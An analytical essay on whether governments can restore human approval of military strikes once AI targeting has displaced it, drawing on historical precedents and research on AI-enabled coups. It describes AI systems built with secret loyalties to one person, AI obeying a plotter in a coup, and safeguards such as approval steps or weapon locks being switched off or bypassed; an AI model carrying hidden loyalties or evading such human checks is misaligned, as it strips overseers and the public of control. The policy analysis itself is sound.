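A state might go to war under an order that an officer must approve every strike. Two months later, headquarters might let software attack whole classes of target without an officer's approval of each strike, and the approving officers might move to other jobs. The government could restore the rule on paper by reissuing the order, but restoring it in practice would take officers who can still judge a target and weapons that cannot fire until an officer approves.

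### One government and its rivals

A government can restore an approval rule without a treaty, which is the main reason for optimism. The usual objection is that its rivals could still act faster. If one side's drones attack on sight while the other's wait for an officer's approval, the side that waits will lose more drones and perhaps some battles.

How much speed matters depends on the target. A warship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts that kind of defence from senior review. An attack on a bridge can wait an hour for approval. Mobile guns and missile launchers are harder cases, because their crews can fire and drive off within minutes. A government worried about its rivals could restore approval rules for attacks on buildings first and for fights between machines later.

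The approvers would not cost much. Five hundred officers, at an assumed $200,000 each, would cost $100 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of the $55 billion that the Trump administration requested for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons group.

A government cannot easily find out whether its rivals have officers approve their strikes. Poison gas leaves traces in soil and lungs, but a strike leaves the same crater whether or not an officer approved it. Generals who dislike the approval rule can therefore claim that the enemy has dropped it, and few people outside the enemy's headquarters could prove them wrong.

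### Legislatures and inquiries

A legislature can act before the armed forces change their minds. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over a president's veto the year American troops left Vietnam. But legislators also worry about falling behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, from November 2026, criticizes "the lagging pace of acquisitions" and the slow use of battlefield lessons in training. Senators with those concerns might see an approval rule as one more delay.

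Legislators might also support restoring an approval rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted more autonomous weapons and a legal duty of human judgment in the same bill. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, so legislators are evidently willing to oppose the Pentagon. It is less clear that they would do so over an approval rule just after a victory.

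An inquiry can put pressure on a reluctant government. In 1975, the year Saigon fell, a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro. President Gerald Ford banned political assassination by executive order in February 1976, before the committee had finished its work. The ban survived, but later administrations decided that killing a terrorism suspect in self-defence or in an armed conflict was not assassination. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war came too late to have such an effect. Its report appeared in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion and long after the government that had joined the war had left office.

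Investigators would also need witnesses and records to show that someone had broken or dropped the rule. Reporters uncovered Israel's order of October 2023 partly because so many soldiers and officials talked to them. An army that had replaced most of those people with software would have fewer witnesses, but it might have better records. A targeting program can log what appeared on an officer's screen and for how many seconds, details that nobody recorded in 1943.

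### Software, skills and wars without an end

Engineers could restore human approval across a whole fleet of drones with one update. American commanders made a simpler change of this kind during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their Patriot air-defence system can fire automatically or wait for its crew. Within days of a battery shooting down a British Tornado and killing both airmen, commanders put launchers on standby so that someone had to act before a missile could launch. Less than two weeks after the Tornado was lost, another battery killed an American pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers made ready without meaning them to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode. The crew did not fully understand how the rest of the system would behave once they had taken the restored human step.

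Bringing back trained people is harder than restoring a software setting. After the Cold War, the US Air Force gave less attention to its nuclear work. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing.

Armed forces can relearn skills, though. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s and resumed in the 2010s, partly because it feared attacks on satellite navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching the subject, so expertise was still available. Target approval has no civilian equivalent, and an army that dismissed all its approvers would have few places to find teachers.

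Lindsay (2023), who studies military technology, gives a reason to doubt that the posts would disappear altogether. Armed forces' coordination problems grew as they came to depend more on information systems. If the same happens with AI, AI will create staff work as well as remove it. But many of the new posts may go to people who manage data and have no authority to refuse a strike.

There may also be no clear end to the war. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a 2024 paper by machine-learning researchers, argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to fight. Wars could then become more frequent, even if each one killed fewer civilians. A government that is always fighting somewhere can always say it is too early to tighten the rules. Still, some governments have tightened them without waiting for peace. Israel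 partly tightened its rules after 29 days, and Lyndon Johnson narrowed nuclear pre-delegation in 1968, during both the Cold War and the Vietnam War.

### When commanders need fewer people

A leadership that wanted to restore the rule could overcome most of these obstacles. But dropping an approval rule gives more power to the people who can now order strikes without approval, and those same people often decide whether to restore the rule.

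*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could make leaders less willing to restore approval rules. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could replace many of them with systems that obey one person. The researchers also worry that someone could build secret loyalties into AI, or that a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves. The open replacement of people matters most for approval rules, because it may be legal. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. But current law might allow the armed forces to program robots simply to obey the president.

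Davidson contrasts this with Ghana, where soldiers who had seized power eventually handed it back to a more democratic government. Dissatisfaction was widespread, and the soldiers could not run the country without the cooperation of other parts of society. He thinks that with sufficiently powerful AI, such rulers might replace the people who refused to cooperate.

An approval rule works similarly on a smaller scale. Suppose each officer has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a plainly unlawful attack, and each decides independently. A leader who needs twenty officers to agree will get their agreement about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a leader who needs only two.

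Real officers influence one another. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. A public refusal can therefore encourage others to refuse, but if nobody objects, everyone may assume that the leader has won. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of the military's AI systems were loyal to a plotter and the rest stood by.

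Commanders may oppose restoring an approval rule because it would delay strikes by minutes or because it would again let other people refuse them. They may cite speed in either case. But if a government will not restore approval even for planned strikes on buildings, where a short wait does very little harm, speed is probably not its main reason.

The theory of AI-enabled coups is untested and focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model already reduces the number of people needed for targeted disruption. That is plausible, but disrupting a government takes far fewer people than running a country. The argument about approval rules applies whenever a few people can direct attacks that used to need the agreement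 of many, even without superhuman AI or a coup.

Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) sets out an earlier version of the argument and an obvious objection to it. Rulers normally have to reward a "winning coalition", the supporters who keep them in office. With autonomous weapons, they could intimidate these supporters instead. The objection is that rulers still need large bureaucracies. Drones also need mechanics, maps and a steady supply of data, and Lindsay's history of coordination problems suggests that this support will not shrink easily. But a mechanic who services a drone may not know what it will attack, and even in a very large organisation, very few people may know about a particular strike in time to refuse.

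*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives other reasons why power might stay distributed. People who have some power now, including voters and journalists, will try hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. Leaders may also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. Similarly, commanders have a selfish reason to keep requiring human approval while their weapons are unreliable, though that reason will weaken as the weapons improve.

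One reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggested in a comment that in a "cynical world" leaders would guard against coups by putting their own allies in charge of supervising AI companies. A government could similarly restore an approval rule on paper by reinstating every post, but fill those posts with people who never refuse approval.

Another reader argued that work against coups could do harm if a takeover by AI itself would be far worse than a human one, because a human takeover might end the competition that makes an AI takeover likely. Someone replying in the same discussion accepted that people should assess each safeguard for its effect on both risks. Requiring human approval of strikes helps with both, since an officer with real authority can stop an unlawful order from a leader or a bad proposal from a machine.

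### Three kinds of war

Restoration should be easiest after a short war fought by a state with a working legislature. The officers who used to give approval would have been away for weeks instead of years, and legislators could question the generals while memories are fresh. The nearest precedent is from 1973, when Congress reasserted its role in decisions about war. But the Vietnam War was long and unpopular, and the United States failed to win it. After a quick victory, many people would credit the looser rules. Legislators would be more likely to act if the war had included a notorious mistake, such as an attack on a school that software had proposed as a target. Even then, they might restore the rules on paper without restoring the practice, as Congress largely did with the War Powers Resolution.

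In a long rivalry without a peace settlement, nobody can say when the emergency is over. The closest parallel is the Korean border, where an armistice stopped the fighting in 1953 but no peace treaty followed. After North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong in 2010, South Korea's defence minister told front-line troops to shoot first and report afterwards, which was a form of pre-delegation. In 2018 the two governments restored some restraint, still without a peace treaty, by agreeing that forces on land and at sea would give two warning broadcasts and fire two rounds of warning shots before attacking. The agreement broke down in 2023 and 2024 as relations worsened.

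The Korean parallel fails in two ways. Each army could hear the other's broadcasts and see its warning shots, but neither could have seen whether an officer had approved a target that software chose. Shooting across the border is also rare, so slower procedures do little harm. They could do more harm between rivals with large drone forces, which might clash every week.

Johnson's 1968 decision on nuclear weapons is a little more encouraging. By then the United States had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack, which probably made it safer not to respond instantly. Better defences against drones might likewise make it safer to wait for human approval.

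Approval rules are least likely to be restored if a leader consolidates control during the war. Davidson told AXRP that leaders who centralise power usually need a justification their supporters can rally behind, and a war provides one. His clearest example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020. After the opposition won control of the legislature in December 2015, a supreme court packed with government supporters blocked most of what it tried to do. So a legislature can restore an approval rule on its own only if courts and officials still respect its laws. But Venezuela was not at war, and its rulers had to keep army officers loyal with jobs and money. A leader with an automated army might depend on officers much less.

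India recovered from a similar episode, also in peacetime. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had the president declare a state of emergency before her cabinet approved it, and her government jailed thousands of opponents. She called an election in 1977 and lost. Her successors amended the constitution to require the cabinet's written agreement before any future emergency. They could strengthen the rule because she had risked an election and accepted the result. 80,000 Hours warns that in a fully automated state, strikes and uprisings would have no effect, and AI could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

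### What governments could do before a war

Five measures might make dropped approval rules easier to restore. None has been tested in a war with heavy use of AI, so the evidence for them comes mostly from other fields.

If a waiver of an approval rule has an expiry date, its supporters have to justify renewing it, rather than its opponents having to organise to end it. American surveillance law provides some evidence that this can work. Congress set an expiry date for 16 provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress voted to end the bulk collection.

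The deadline probably would not have been enough without Snowden's leak. American national emergencies also lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Renewing a waiver for AI weapons could become just as routine, especially if the deadline fell during a war.

Interrogation rules offer some evidence that a statute can protect a restored limit. After the attacks of 2001, the CIA used waterboarding and other brutal methods on prisoners. In 2009 Barack Obama issued an executive order restricting interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual, and Congress made that limit law in 2015. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding but did not do so in his first term. His defence secretary also opposed waterboarding, so the statute may not have been decisive. Still, the interrogation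 limit survived Trump's first term, unlike Obama's rules on drone strikes.

The Senate's draft on autonomous weapons would give the human-judgment standard similar protection. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Definitions are another weak point. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. If a law covers only autonomous weapons, officials can get round it by classifying a new system as semi-autonomous.

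**Preserved decision records.** According to Liang, the Senate's draft would require targeting records, but investigators would also want to know what the officer saw, how long the officer spent on the target and which version of the software proposed it. Much of what historians know about Britain's area bombing comes from directives and letters that officials kept.

Officials can also destroy records. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and prosecutors charged nobody over it. A second copy held outside the chain of command would be harder to erase. Logs can also mislead, because an officer who knows that someone will check the time spent on each target may leave the target on the screen while doing something else.

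Armed forces could keep a reserve of trained approvers and test them regularly. The work requires sustained attention, which is difficult when mistakes are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An officer checking good software for rare errors has a similar task.

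Airport security agencies deal with this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. Military trainers could similarly put deliberately bad targets into exercises and record who rejected them. But an army short of money may cut posts that mainly slow down exercises in peacetime. Officers also need to believe that a refusal will not damage their careers, which training cannot ensure.

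Approval rules may be easier to restore after a war if weapons are designed to work with approval switched on. If engineers design a drone swarm to attack without waiting for approval, adding an approval step later may make it perform badly, and commanders will have a good reason to switch the step off. The coded locks on American nuclear weapons are evidence that engineers can build an approval rule into hardware, though officers may have defeated some of the locks by setting the code to eight zeros.

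Jamming is a more immediate problem for drones. A drone that needs approval by radio cannot receive it if the enemy blocks the signal. The drone must then either abandon the attack or go ahead without approval, and a commander who is losing will be tempted to set drones to attack without it. Remote updates are also a risk, because a hacker who gained access could switch off the approval requirement.

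Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that no one can remove certain safeguards alone, and that leaders may not even consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. One of their examples is a company's terms of service, enforced by technical means. That safeguard is now weaker in the United States, because the June 2026 order prohibits companies from having the ability to disable AI that American forces depend on. However, 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Giving a court or legislature a second copy of the targeting records carries less of this risk, because whoever holds the copy can expose a breach but cannot order a strike.
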